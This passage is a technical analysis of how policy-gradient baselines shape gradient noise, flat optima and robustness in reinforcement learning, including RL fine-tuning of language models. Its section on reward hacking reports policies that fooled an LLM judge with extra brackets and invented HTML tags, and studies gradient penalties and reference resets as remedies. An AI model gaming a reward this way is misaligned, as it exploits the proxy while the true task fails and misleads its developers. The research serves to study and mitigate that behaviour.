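apart from a constant addition. Here $h$ is the curvature and $k$ is the coefficient of $\delta^2$ in the mean squared update per unit of $\nabla\mu_\theta$. The miss stays bounded only if $h<8/(k\eta)$. The exact gradient has $k=4$ and a limit of $2/\eta$. With sampled actions, $k$ is 12 for the value and minimum-variance baselines, 18 for no baseline, and 218 for $b=1$ when $\tau=0.1$.

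| Baseline on target | Noise coefficient $\kappa$ | $\kappa$ at $\tau=0.1$ | Highest stable curvature at $\tau=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-3\tau^2$ (minimum-variance) | $6\tau^2$ | 0.06 | $0.67/\eta$ |
| $-\tau^2$ (value baseline) | $10\tau^2$ | 0.10 | $0.67/\eta$ |
| 0 | $15\tau^2$ | 0.15 | $0.44/\eta$ |
| 1 | $15\tau^2+6+1/\tau^2$ | about 106 | $0.04/\eta$ |

A badly wrong baseline therefore makes many peaks unstable that would be stable with a good one. But replacing the value baseline with the minimum-variance baseline doesn't change which peaks are stable. In this task the two baselines always differ by $2\tau^2$, however far the mean is from its target, so the value baseline's extra noise doesn't grow with that distance and only increases the constant jitter.

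That jitter can still cause drift. If the mean is the product $uv$ from the label-noise example, with a target of 1, each update multiplies the imbalance $u^2-v^2$ by exactly $1-\eta^2g^2$, where $g$ is the sampled gradient with respect to the mean. Near the target, the average of $g^2$ is $\kappa$. With $\eta=0.001$ and $\tau=0.1$, the expected imbalance halves in about 6,500 steps with $b=1$, about 7 million with the value baseline, and about 12 million with the minimum-variance baseline.

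In this example, a poor baseline makes training drift towards flatter parameters about a thousand times faster than the value baseline does. But the policy is the same at every point on the curve $uv=1$, so the drift does not change behaviour. It could do so only if the mean came from a model in which flatter parameters compute a different function in unfamiliar states, such as a diagonal linear network. The covariance has the same form in that model, so the label-noise results suggest that a poor baseline would favour policies with smaller coefficients, though nobody appears to have tested this.

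With $D$ independent action dimensions, the coefficient is $(2D+8)\tau^2$ for the value baseline and $(2D+4)\tau^2$ for the minimum-variance baseline, so at $D=10$ the value baseline has only about 17% more noise. Errors in the critic's predictions could make a larger difference. An independent error of variance $\nu$ adds $\nu/\tau^2$ to the coefficient. With $\tau=0.1$, a typical error of 0.1 adds 1, which is ten times the coefficient for an exact value baseline at $D=1$.

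The result also depends on keeping $\tau$ fixed. If the policy learns its spread, this reward favours making $\tau$ as small as possible. As $\tau$ shrinks, the noise with an exact value baseline vanishes, while the noise from a critic with a fixed typical error grows like $1/\tau^2$. A critic's accuracy may therefore matter most once the policy's spread is small.

### A softmax policy near certainty

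Language models choose tokens with a softmax policy. For such a policy, *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the Fisher matrix with respect to the action parameters as

$$F=\mathrm{diag}(\pi)-\pi\pi^{\top},$$

where $\pi$ is the vector of action probabilities. If one action's probability approaches 1, every entry of this matrix approaches zero. The noise from any bounded baseline error then dies out.

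Suppose the policy almost always chooses the best action. Let $\varepsilon_c$ be the small probability of alternative $c$, let $r_c$ be its reward, and let $\Delta_c$ be the amount by which that reward falls short of the best. Let $w_c$ be the direction in parameter space that raises the best action's parameter and lowers that of $c$ by the same amount. To leading order,

$$F\approx\sum_c\varepsilon_c\,w_cw_c^{\top},\qquad -\nabla^2J\approx\sum_c\varepsilon_c\,\Delta_c\,w_cw_c^{\top},\qquad \Sigma_b\approx\sum_c\varepsilon_c\,(r_c-b)^2\,w_cw_c^{\top}.$$

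All three sums involve the same directions but weight them differently. An alternative's weight in the curvature depends on how much worse it is, while its weight in the noise depends on how far its reward is from the baseline. For the three actions with rewards 1, 0.7 and 0, the weights are as follows, before multiplying by each alternative's probability.

| | Towards the 0.7 action | Towards the 0 action |
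|---|---|---|
| Curvature of the return | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Noise with the value baseline (about 1) | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Noise with no baseline | 0.49 | 0 |
| Noise with the minimum-variance baseline (about 0.35 if the two alternatives are equally likely) | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Noise with a baseline of −1 | 2.89 | 1.00 |

The value baseline concentrates noise where mistakes greatly reduce the return, so its noise lines up fairly well with the curvature. The minimum-variance baseline has less noise but spreads it evenly, and removing the baseline puts all the noise in the direction where the return curves least. Baselines can therefore differ in the direction of their noise as well as its size, and comparing total variances would miss the difference in direction.

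In a neural network, even this partial match can fail. The action parameters become outputs of the network, which adds a term to the curvature that depends on the outputs' second derivatives with respect to the weights. In squared-error regression, this term vanishes at a perfect fit. For a softmax policy, it contains the same factor $\varepsilon_c\Delta_c$ as the main term, so both shrink at the same rate and the extra term never becomes negligible relative to the main one.

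The noise also never balances the gradient. In the two-action example with a value baseline, the expected loss per step from noise late in training is about $\eta/2$ times the expected gain from the gradient. Both shrink together, so with small steps the policy keeps becoming more certain on average. By contrast, a Gaussian policy with a fixed spread keeps fluctuating around its best mean.

Low noise may therefore indicate certainty rather than robustness. When the probability of the better action rises from 99% to 99.99%, the Fisher matrix shrinks by a factor of about 100. A network that has memorized the answer to a training prompt can be just as certain as one that has learned a general method. Baseline noise would then be small for both, even if they answered new prompts very differently.

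Developers can keep the noise going by rewarding the policy for remaining random, but then the amount of noise depends partly on how strongly they reward randomness. A softmax policy is also rarely certain about everything. Prompts that a model solves half the time can still produce substantial noise in parameters the model also uses for prompts it has mastered, so the two-action calculation may understate how long the noise lasts.

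### The variance penalty with fresh samples

Smith and colleagues derived a variance penalty for shuffled SGD, a different mechanism that doesn't require noise to persist at the solution. It requires each batch to appear once per pass through the data, so that the cross terms $\eta^2H_kg_j$ pair each batch's gradient only with the Hessians of other batches. The absence of the pairs $H_kg_k$ creates the variance term.

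Policy-gradient training can draw new actions for every update. Successive batches are then independent, and on average the cross term becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[H_kg_j]=\nabla^2J\,\nabla J=\tfrac12\nabla|\nabla J|^2 .$$

To this order, the average update has no variance term and follows $J-\tfrac{\eta}{4}|\nabla J|^2$, as it would with exact gradients. The noise enters at the next order, through $\tfrac12\eta^2\,\nabla\mathrm{tr}(\nabla^2J\,\Sigma)$ with $\Sigma$ held constant in the derivative. Terms of this kind produce the drift under label noise, so fresh sampling removes the variance term but not the mechanism behind that drift.

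PPO restores some of the penalty because it goes through each batch several times, using the same minibatches in shuffled order. The penalty then includes the variance between minibatches, part of which comes from baseline errors.

The effect is probably weak. In the two-action example without clipping, if independent baseline errors have variance $\nu$ and each minibatch contains $B$ actions, the restored penalty adds a push of at most $\eta\nu/2B$ times the reward gradient. With $\eta=0.1$, $\nu=1$ and $B=64$, this is less than a thousandth of the gradient. The push also favours whichever action is already more likely, because the noise shrinks as that action becomes more likely. The penalty therefore makes the policy in this example more certain, which has nothing to do with robustness.

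### How much noise a group mean adds

Improving a baseline can change the outcome through noise only if baseline error makes up a substantial part of the total gradient noise. If a language model's answers are sampled in groups of $G$, and each answer's baseline is the average reward of the other $G-1$, the baseline error has variance $\mathrm{Var}(R)/(G-1)$. If the squared score is also unrelated to the squared deviation of the reward from its mean, this error adds about $1/(G-1)$ of the noise that an exact value baseline would leave, or about 14% with eight answers per group.

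*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) explains the small penalty by rewriting the gradient estimate as an average over pairs of answers. Each pair contributes half the product of the difference in reward and the difference in score. For a given prompt, the noise consists of the value baseline's noise, which falls as $1/G$, and a second part that falls as $1/G^2$. The paper treats the second part as negligible at $G = 64$ answers per prompt, the number used for the DeepSeekMath model.

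The exact formula comes from Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*. With $B$ prompts and $G$ answers to each, the total variance is

$$\frac{c_1}{B}+\frac{c_2}{BG}+\frac{c_3}{BG(G-1)}.$$

The first term comes from sampling prompts. The second is the noise that would remain with an exact value baseline, and the third comes from estimating that baseline from the other answers. The same calculation with covariance matrices gives the third term the shape $\mathrm{Var}(R)\,F+\nabla J\,\nabla J^{\top}$ for each prompt. So the error in the group mean produces Fisher-shaped noise, plus a component along the gradient.

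Gong and colleagues estimated these quantities at training step 150 for two Qwen2.5 models on five sets of maths problems. They found $c_3/c_2$ between 0.91 and 1.01, so the baseline error adds 13% to 14% to the second term with eight answers per prompt ($G=8$). In the two-action example at $p=0.9$, the ratio is only 0.28, and the baseline error adds 4%.

| Problems | Noise from sampling answers, including baseline error | Noise from baseline error alone |
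|---|---|---|
| Base conversion | 51% | 6% |
| Prime factorization | 86% | 10% |
| Decimal arithmetic | 80% | 10% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 98% | 11% |
| DAPO-Math-17k | 99% | 12% |

This supports one assumption of the flatness argument, that most of the gradient noise comes from sampling actions. It also suggests that a more accurate value estimate would change little, because even removing the baseline error would reduce the total variance by at most 12%. If the stability limit from supervised learning applied, training could then settle in solutions only about 6% sharper. But with two answers per prompt, the baseline error roughly doubles the noise from sampling answers, so small groups could behave differently.

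Gong and colleagues included only the last four blocks of each model for computational reasons, and noise in the earlier layers might divide up differently. Their ratios also provide little evidence about how far the value baseline is from the minimum-variance baseline. Zhou and colleagues assume that reward and squared score are uncorrelated for each prompt, which makes the two baselines coincide. They defend this assumption by citing the success of algorithms that use the value baseline, which is only indirect evidence.

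A ratio of $c_3/c_2\approx1$ does not confirm the condition. With rewards of 0 and 1, a relationship between reward and squared score affects this ratio in opposite directions for prompts the model usually solves and prompts it usually fails. These effects can cancel in the average even when the value baseline is far from optimal on individual prompts.

### Combining a value model with a group mean

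Small groups give unreliable averages, and a value model's predictions can be systematically wrong. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *V0.5*, combine the two. Their method relies on the value model when its prediction is close to the group average and shifts towards the group average when they disagree. To justify accepting some bias in the baseline, they prove the bound

$$\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_b\;\le\;\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_V+\mathrm{tr}\,F\cdot\mathbb{E}[(b-V)^2]+L\,\big|\mathbb{E}[b-V]\big| ,$$

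where $L$ is a constant. This is the trace of the covariance formula above, with the cross term replaced by its largest possible size, so $L=2\,|\mathrm{Cov}(R,|s|^2)|$. The bound correctly shows why $\mathrm{tr}\,F$ amplifies baseline errors. But it treats all bias as harmful, whereas bias towards the minimum-variance baseline reduces the noise.

In the two-action example at $p=0.9$, a baseline 0.8 below the value reduces the noise variance to zero. The bound allows a variance of 0.23, four times the value baseline's variance of 0.0576. Zhang and colleagues call the value baseline's variance the "theoretical minimum", but the lower baseline in this example has less. Their proof also assumes that the baseline is independent of the answer it applies to, but the group average in their method includes that answer's own reward.

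In their experiment with a 4-billion-parameter language model, gradients were smaller and steadier than with GRPO, as they should be with a more accurate baseline. However, the runs differed in other ways, including a penalty in the GRPO run for moving away from the original model, so the baseline may not account for the whole difference.

### How Adam and normalization change the noise

The calculations so far assume that each update is the gradient times a fixed step size. Adam also divides the gradient by the root-mean-square size of recent gradients, which includes the noise. In the two-action example at $p=0.9$, this divisor is 0.09 with the minimum-variance baseline, the same as the average gradient, but about 0.26 with the value baseline. If momentum is ignored, the average step with the value baseline is therefore only 35% as large as with the minimum-variance baseline.

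When noise makes up most of the gradient, quadrupling its variance doubles the divisor in Adam's update, which halves the average progress per step and leaves the random movement about the same size. A poor baseline therefore acts much like a smaller learning rate, as the standard view would predict, but it also makes the random movement larger relative to the progress, so the noisier run is not just a slower copy of the less noisy one.

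Adam also changes the directions of the noise. It divides a parameter's update by a larger number when that parameter's gradient is noisier, which makes the noise roughly equal across parameters. This weakens the noise's alignment with curvature, at least where steep directions correspond to individual parameters.

For the Gaussian policy with mean $uv$, the gradient is $gv$ for $u$ and $gu$ for $v$. If both parameters are positive and noise determines Adam's divisors, the divisors are proportional to $v$ and $u$. Both parameters then receive the same update, so $u-v$ never changes and the drift towards $u=v$ stops, even with a terrible baseline. In practice, Adam would not cancel the drift exactly, because the divisors are running averages and momentum mixes successive gradients. Still, a drift that baseline noise produces under plain gradient ascent may be much weaker under Adam.

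Many programs also normalize the *advantages*, the differences between rewards and baselines. A common method is to subtract the batch average and divide by the standard deviation. Subtracting the average removes any baseline error that is the same across the batch. Independent errors remain and increase the standard deviation. If their variance is three times that of the original advantages, the standard deviation doubles and the average step halves. The total noise stays about the same if the size of the advantages is unrelated to the size of the scores.

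GRPO usually divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. With a softmax policy, this amplifies the gradient noise on prompts that the model nearly always solves, because their standard deviation is small. In the two-action example with the value baseline, dividing by the true standard deviation would make the noise variance $(2p-1)^2$, which approaches 1 rather than 0 as the policy becomes certain.

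With groups of eight, the increase is smaller. Late in training, a typical group with unequal rewards has seven correct answers and one wrong one, and dividing by its standard deviation multiplies the noise variance by about nine. Such groups become rarer as the policy improves, and groups with equal rewards contribute nothing, so the noise still falls to zero. Zhang and colleagues calculate the divisor from their combined baseline rather than from the spread within a small group. At an estimated success rate of 99%, dividing by it multiplies the noise variance by about 25.

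The noise can grow relative to the gradient even while its absolute size shrinks. *Delightful Policy Gradient* (Osband, 2026) shows the consequences in a simulation with 100 actions, one of them correct. Every update had the same length, as a simplified model of training with adaptive optimizers and limits on gradient size. Updates lined up increasingly well with the true gradient early on, but the alignment later worsened because each wrong action, though rare by then, caused a large sideways movement.

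A short calculation shows that, with Osband's batches of 100 samples and a value baseline, the squared size of the sideways noise is about 2% of the squared gradient when the policy succeeds half the time, and about 98% when it succeeds 99% of the time. If the update length is fixed, a softmax policy therefore keeps moving at random after plain gradient ascent would have nearly stopped.

That movement provides the persistence that the flatness argument needs, but it doesn't restore the match between the noise and the curvature. It also complicates experiments, because two runs that use different baselines with Adam at the same learning rate differ in effective step size as well as noise. Step size affects which solutions are stable, so a difference between the final policies could come from either.

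## Do policies at flat reward optima behave differently?

Even if baseline noise did push training towards flat optima, this would matter only if the policies there behaved differently. They need not, since the flat and sharp parameter settings of the model $f=uv$ give the same output. Researchers have studied the question by deliberately seeking flat optima, mostly with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) or a penalty on the gradient norm.

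### From flat parameters to robust actions

The most direct argument comes from Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*. Take a Gaussian policy with mean $\mu_\theta$ and a fixed spread. A small change $\epsilon$ in the parameters moves the mean by about $J\epsilon$, where the *Jacobian* $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the mean with respect to the parameters. Moving the mean has the same effect as adding a shift to every sampled action. So if the return stays the same for every parameter change up to size $E$, it also stays the same when something disturbs the actions by a shift that one of those parameter changes could have produced. Lee and Yoon give the size $\Delta$ of the disturbances that the policy can tolerate as

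$$\Delta\le\|J\|\,E+O(E^2).$$

This is an upper limit, but a guarantee of robustness needs a lower one. The norm $\|J\|$ measures how far a parameter change can move the action in the most sensitive direction. The same change moves the action less in other directions, so flatness covers only smaller disturbances there. A parameter change also moves the actions in all states in a coordinated way, while a gust of wind can push a robot differently at every moment.

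The Jacobian also brings back the problem of rescaling. Suppose the mean action is $uv$, its target is 1, and the return falls with the square of its distance from the target. At $u=v=1$, the parameters can move about seven times as far as at $u=10$, $v=0.1$ before the return falls by a given amount. But the Jacobian is also about seven times smaller at $u=v=1$, so the same error in the actions lowers the return equally for both policies.

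Lee and Yoon offer only an informal argument about changes in the rewards or the dynamics. A slightly different reward function should move the peak of the return slightly, and a policy on a flat peak loses less when the peak moves. They expect the same for different dynamics, which change the rewards that follow an action.

### Robots under changed conditions

Lee and Yoon tested this by adding SAM to PPO. At each update, SAM moves the parameters a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that most reduces the return, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original parameters. They trained three simulated robots with five random seeds each, then changed the conditions.

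| Change after training | Robot | Return with PPO | Return with PPO and SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the actions | HalfCheetah | 4,758 → 1,469 | 6,523 → 4,949 |
| | Hopper | 3,217 → 1,467 | 3,766 → 2,312 |
| | Walker2d | 4,883 → 607 | 5,129 → 2,033 |
| Torso 20% heavier | HalfCheetah | 4,837 → 3,865 | 6,562 → 6,210 |
| | Hopper | 3,215 → 1,556 | 3,499 → 3,508 |
| | Walker2d | 4,957 → 782 | 5,205 → 5,284 |
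| Friction 12% lower | HalfCheetah | 4,723 → 4,774 | 6,562 → 6,539 |
| | Hopper | 3,075 → 1,580 | 3,500 → 2,728 |
| | Walker2d | 4,996 → 4,756 | 5,073 → 5,134 |

The most striking result is from Walker2d, where the two methods earned nearly the same return in training, but one policy failed almost completely when the torso was made heavier and the other was unaffected. The HalfCheetah results are harder to interpret because SAM also produced a much better policy under the original conditions.

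It is less clear that flatness caused the improvement. SAM reduced the curvature in the steepest direction about 55-fold for HalfCheetah and 27-fold for Walker2d, but only by 38% for Hopper. Yet with the heavier torso, Hopper lost half its return under PPO and none under SAM. Policies can also become robust in other ways. Those trained against an adversary that pushes the robot lost only about 50 points on Hopper and Walker2d with the heavier torso.

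One of Lee and Yoon's experiments is close to a test of baseline noise. They added random noise to every reward during training and then measured the return without it. Such noise enters the update in the same way as an independent baseline error, since both change $R-b$ by a random amount. PPO's return fell by 23% on HalfCheetah, 7% on Hopper and 54% on Walker2d. With SAM it fell by 8%, 4% and 17%. However, the noise also corrupted the critic's training targets, and they didn't report whether the noisier runs ended at flatter or more robust policies.

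The benefit of SAM also depended heavily on $\rho$. On Hopper, 0.01 worked best, 0.005 gave little improvement over PPO, and 0.05 made training unstable. If deliberately seeking flatness barely helps at half the best $\rho$, a weak preference for flatness from baseline noise might not change behaviour noticeably. *Robust Policy Gradient Optimization through Parameter Perturbation in Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that perturbs the policy's parameters during optimization to smooth the loss landscape. This is closer to noise than SAM is, but the designer still chooses the size of the perturbations.

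### Why reward hacking might produce sharp optima

Developers of language models often can't measure what they want directly, so they train on a *proxy reward*. This may be the score from a *reward model*, a network trained on comparisons between answers. A policy can learn to score highly on the proxy by behaviour that the designers didn't want, which is called *reward hacking*. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presents an argument that hacking often corresponds to sharp optima:

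1. A penalty on the squared length of the gradient steers training towards flat optima.
2. At a flat optimum, the proxy reward changes slowly around the policy's typical action. This extends Lee and Yoon's result to optima where the return can fall slightly, and it assumes a Gaussian policy and a proxy reward that is smooth in the action.
3. If the true reward also changes slowly, then two similar actions with very different proxy rewards reveal an error in the proxy.

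The researchers measure this error with the *Bradley–Terry loss*. A reward model that gives two answers the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$ predicts that people prefer the first with probability $\sigma(r_1-r_2)$. The loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer people actually preferred. Suppose the true rewards of similar answers differ by at most $c$. If a fraction $P$ of the pairs sampled from the policy are similar but have proxy rewards more than $K$ apart, with $K>c$, then

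$$\text{loss of the proxy}-\text{loss of the true reward}\;\ge\;2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(c)\big)^2\,P.$$

With $c=0.5$, $K=3$ and a tenth of the pairs, the excess is at least 0.022. For comparison, random guessing gives a loss of 0.693.

The inequality implies that sharp differences guarantee errors, but a proxy without them can still be inaccurate. For example, a proxy that gave every answer the same score would be perfectly flat and useless. The bound on sharp differences also contains a term that depends on the policy's spread and doesn't vanish even at a perfectly flat optimum.

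Applying the argument to language models requires a measure of similarity under which similar answers have similar true rewards. In mathematics, changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. The researchers acknowledge that the true reward may not be continuous in such tasks, and rely on experiments to support the argument for language models.

### Reference resets

Developers often discourage reward hacking with a *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the model from before this stage of training. With *reference resets*, the current policy becomes the new reference every few hundred steps.

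The researchers tested resets on summarizing Reddit posts. A large reward model served as the true reward and labelled the data used to train a smaller proxy reward model. They measured how often the policy's summary scored higher than a reference summary under the true reward.

| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
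| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

In a run with Pythia 1B, they also tracked the length of the gradient, the sharpness and the Bradley–Terry loss. To measure sharpness, they perturbed the parameters in 32 random ways and recorded the largest fall in the proxy reward. After each reset, the gradient grew as the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient, the sharpness and the reward model's error all decreased.

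This is evidence of a link, but a softmax policy's gradient also shrinks simply because the policy becomes more certain.

Resets could also help simply by weakening the KL penalty. With penalty strength $\beta$ and reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{R/\beta}$. Using that policy as the next reference adds another factor of $e^{R/\beta}$, so $k$ rounds have the same optimum as one round with strength $\beta/k$. The researchers therefore tried weaker fixed penalties and a penalty that fell from round to round, but neither matched resets. In one comparison, runs with and without resets reached similar proxy rewards after 1,200 steps, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets.

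So the path training takes can affect the true reward even when the proxy reward is about the same. The researchers attribute the benefit to SGD's implicit bias toward small gradients. But they also suggest that each new reference keeps the policy near a good region it has already found, which would help even without any bias toward flatness.

The implicit preference also doesn't depend on a noisy baseline, because the gradient penalty that Smith and colleagues derived from finite steps is present even with exact gradients. If that penalty explains why resets help, they would still help with a better baseline.

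### Penalizing the gradient directly

The same researchers then added an explicit penalty on the squared length of the gradient. To estimate how this squared length changes with the parameters, they computed the gradient, moved the parameters slightly along it, computed the gradient again, and took the difference. Subtracting a multiple of this difference should steer training towards smaller gradients.

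They tested this on the GSM8K word problems. In some runs a rule checked the answers, and in others a language model with 1.5 billion parameters was given the correct answer and scored them from 1 to 5. The table gives the true accuracy on test problems.

| Training method | 0.5B model, rule | 0.5B model, judge | 1.5B model, rule | 1.5B model, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
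| No regularization | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

Without regularization, the 1.5B model became far worse at the task than before training. Policies learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. In an unregularized run with the 0.5B model, the gradient grew as the policy began to fool the judge. For the 1.5B model, the gradient penalty recovered most of the accuracy lost by training with a judge instead of a rule.

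The results for the 0.5B model are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations of at most 3.8 points, so the advantage over the KL penalty is probably real. The researchers report no measure of spread for the 1.5B model. They also didn't tune the strength of the KL penalty for these tasks, and the penalty may have been too strong, since it lowered the smaller model's accuracy with the rule.

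The gradient penalty also did better when a reward model supplied the proxy reward. On general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter model beat the reference answers 59.2% of the time with the gradient penalty, compared with 52.8% with the KL penalty and 49.2% with resets. The researchers repeated the procedure three times with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The gradient penalty won twice, but resets won by 42.4% to 40.2% in the repetition with the most accurate reward model. This would be expected if the penalty mainly prevents reward hacking.

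The gradient penalty had a similar effect on harder mathematics problems, where a rule checked the answers. Without regularization, accuracy on the hardest fifth of the problems rose from 11.7% to 15.2% and then slipped to 14.3%, while accuracy on the easiest stayed high. With the penalty, accuracy on the hardest fifth rose to 16.2%.

All of these runs used the group's average reward as the baseline, so they can't show whether a noisier baseline would have had a similar effect.

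### Does the penalty really act on flatness?

The method may not penalize exactly what the theory requires. The researchers compute both gradients from the same sampled answers, without correcting for the shifted policy's different probabilities of producing them. The difference between the gradients then includes only one part of the return's Hessian, $\mathbb{E}[R\,\nabla^2\log\pi]$, and omits the other, $\mathbb{E}[R\,s\,s^\top]$.

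In the two-action example, the estimated penalty would be zero, because the second derivative of the log-probability is the same for both actions and the rewards minus their group average sum to zero. In a neural network, the remaining part is nonzero but isn't the full curvature of the return.

The researchers could restore the missing part by correcting for the changed probabilities or by sampling new answers from the shifted policy. In tests with one seed each, both did worse than the simple method at three of four penalty strengths. The researchers attribute the poor result from sampling new answers to higher variance. The simple method may work for a reason other than the flatness of the return.

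### Flat but wrong optima

The researchers acknowledge that a flat optimum of the proxy can be wrong, in which case their penalty could even encourage hacking. They didn't observe this, but it is easy to imagine. Suppose a reward model gives longer answers slightly higher scores on every topic. A policy can be long-winded in many ways, and small changes to its parameters wouldn't change that, so the optimum for this form of hacking could be very flat.

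In a LessWrong discussion, *Replacing RL w Parameter Based Evolutionary Strategies*, one participant raises a more general version of this objection. They doubt that reward hacking is usually more brittle than intended behaviour, because the distinction between the two exists only for the designers, not for the model or the reward function. If so, there is no reason to expect the two to differ in their sensitivity to parameter changes. The participant suggests measuring how the reward varies around solutions that hack it. The GSM8K runs offer some evidence that the gradient grows during one kind of hacking, in which odd formatting fools a judge, but little evidence about broad biases such as a preference for length.

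Flatness with respect to the parameters may also not be enough by itself. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) trains image generators on a reward model's scores and flattens the reward with respect to changes in both the image and the parameters. This combination reduced reward hacking the most. Flattening with respect to the image addresses sharp features of the reward model itself, which changing the policy's gradient noise would not remove.

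### Answer diversity

Flat optima might also affect how many different solutions a policy can produce. Training on right-or-wrong rewards usually improves *Pass@1*, the chance that a single answer is correct. But it can reduce *Pass@256*, the chance that at least one of 256 answers is correct, because the policy concentrates on a few ways of solving each problem. The preprint *Flat-RLVR* tests whether applying SAM every few steps prevents this.

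The paper's theoretical argument is that, under certain conditions, SAM slows the growth of the log-probability gap between a more likely correct answer and a less likely one. The analysis keeps the $s\,s^\top$ part of the Hessian, which the gradient penalty omits, and treats the other part as negligible. But the main proposition assumes that SAM's total correction to the gap outweighs the neglected terms, which is equivalent to assuming the conclusion. The better evidence is a measurement on a fixed set of answers, where the gap grew less with SAM than with ordinary GRPO.

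| Model and task | GRPO, Pass@1 / Pass@256 | GRPO with SAM, Pass@1 / Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 15.6% / 64.8% | 15.2% / 67.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics | 6.5% / 48.4% | 6.5% / 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 18.5% / 59.4% | 18.2% / 61.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, programming | 56.7% / 85.6% | 54.5% / 89.6% |

The mathematics results are averages over five test sets and three seeds, and their 95% intervals overlap. SAM also raised the average Pass@256 when combined with two variants of GRPO, so the consistent direction is more persuasive than any single comparison. But SAM showed no clear gain on MATH500, the largest test set. Most of the improvement came from AIME exams, which have 30 problems each. On the 2026 exam, the Qwen model's increase from 44.4% to 52.2% amounts to seven more solved problems across three runs.

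The programming result is clearer, since the intervals for Pass@256 don't overlap. But SAM's results lie between those of GRPO and the untrained model, which had a Pass@1 of 42.3% and a Pass@256 of 91.5%. SAM may therefore have preserved diversity partly by weakening the effect of training. Comparing SAM with an earlier GRPO checkpoint that has the same Pass@1 would help test this.

But weaker training doesn't explain everything. On the mathematics problems, the Qwen model trained with GRPO could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems it could solve before, and it gained 5.4%. With SAM, it lost only 2.8% and gained 6.3%.

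The policy trained with SAM was also flatter. Small random changes to its parameters raised the loss by 0.06, compared with 0.44 for GRPO. But the method also subtracts the mean from each gradient and adjusts SAM's radius to the difficulty of the prompt, so flatness may not account for the whole effect. On Llama, a method without SAM that gives easy prompts less weight reached almost the same Pass@256, 50.3%.

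### Temporary randomness with lasting effects

Developers can encourage a policy to vary its actions by adding a reward for *entropy*, a measure of how random its choices are. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* examines whether this reward makes policies more robust. The researchers trained ten PPO policies at each of five strengths of the reward, including zero, on two chaotic systems. They reduced the entropy reward to zero over the first quarter of training, so all the policies trained on the same objective for the rest.

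Afterwards, they added noise to what the policies observed. In the Lorenz system, a simple model of convection, policies that had started with more entropy generally lost less performance. In the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system, which describes unstable waves, robustness improved up to an intermediate strength and then got worse. More early randomness therefore had a lasting effect but didn't always help.

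The researchers used the trace of the Fisher matrix as a proxy for flatness. The less robust policies tended to have larger traces, especially in some states. But for a Gaussian policy with one action dimension, the trace is the average of $|\nabla\mu_\theta|^2/\tau^2$, where $\tau$ is the spread. Doubling the spread divides the trace by four even if the average action in every state stays the same. A lower trace may therefore mean only that the policy kept more of its randomness. The entropy reward also changed which actions the policies tried early in training, so the policies trained with it may have become more robust because they learned from different experiences.

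Entropy can also make policies robust without relying on flat parameters or noisy gradients. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) proves that a policy trained on an objective with a regularizer such as entropy is also the best policy for a worst-case reward. This result doesn't directly explain the experiments on chaotic systems, because the entropy reward there had disappeared long before training ended.

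## How noise decides between equally rewarded strategies

When two strategies earn the same training reward, the average gradient doesn't favour either of them, so there is no progress from one to the other for noise to slow. Noise can still move the policy between them, and the baseline partly determines whether it does.

### Two actions that both pay 1

Suppose both actions in the two-action example always pay 1. The policy chooses the first with probability $p=\sigma(\theta)$, starting at $p=0.5$, and the step size is 0.1. With a baseline of 1, the reward minus the baseline is zero for both actions, so $p$ stays at 0.5. With no baseline, the first update changes $\theta$ by 0.05 in the direction that makes the sampled action more likely.

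These moves average to zero, so $\theta$ follows a random walk. If the steps stayed the same size, the standard deviation after 1,000 updates would be $0.05\sqrt{1000}\approx1.6$, and a run one standard deviation from the mean would have $p$ near 0.83 or 0.17. The steps actually get smaller as the policy becomes more certain, which reduces the standard deviation to about 1.4 and puts $p$ for such a run near 0.80 or 0.20. Two runs that differ only in their sampled actions can therefore end up with opposite preferences, while exact gradients would leave both at 0.5.

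A baseline of 2 also breaks the tie. Each update then moves the policy away from the sampled action, but the random walk has the same mean and variance as with no baseline. So breaking the tie doesn't require committal updates, which matter so much when rewards are unequal.

The policy never settles permanently on either action. The steps in $\theta$ average to zero and never exceed 0.1, and such a process either settles at a finite value or swings without limit in both directions. $\theta$ can't settle because the noise is nonzero at every finite value. The policy therefore eventually puts almost all its probability on one action and later on the other, but the reversals take longer and longer, and real training stops long before most of them.

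### Several correct answers to one prompt

Ties like this occur in language models whenever a prompt has several correct answers. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves that the standard objective does not depend on how a policy divides its probability among them. The division matters if conditions change. If one of four correct answers stops working, a policy that uses all four equally loses a quarter of its reward, while a policy that uses only one may lose all of it.

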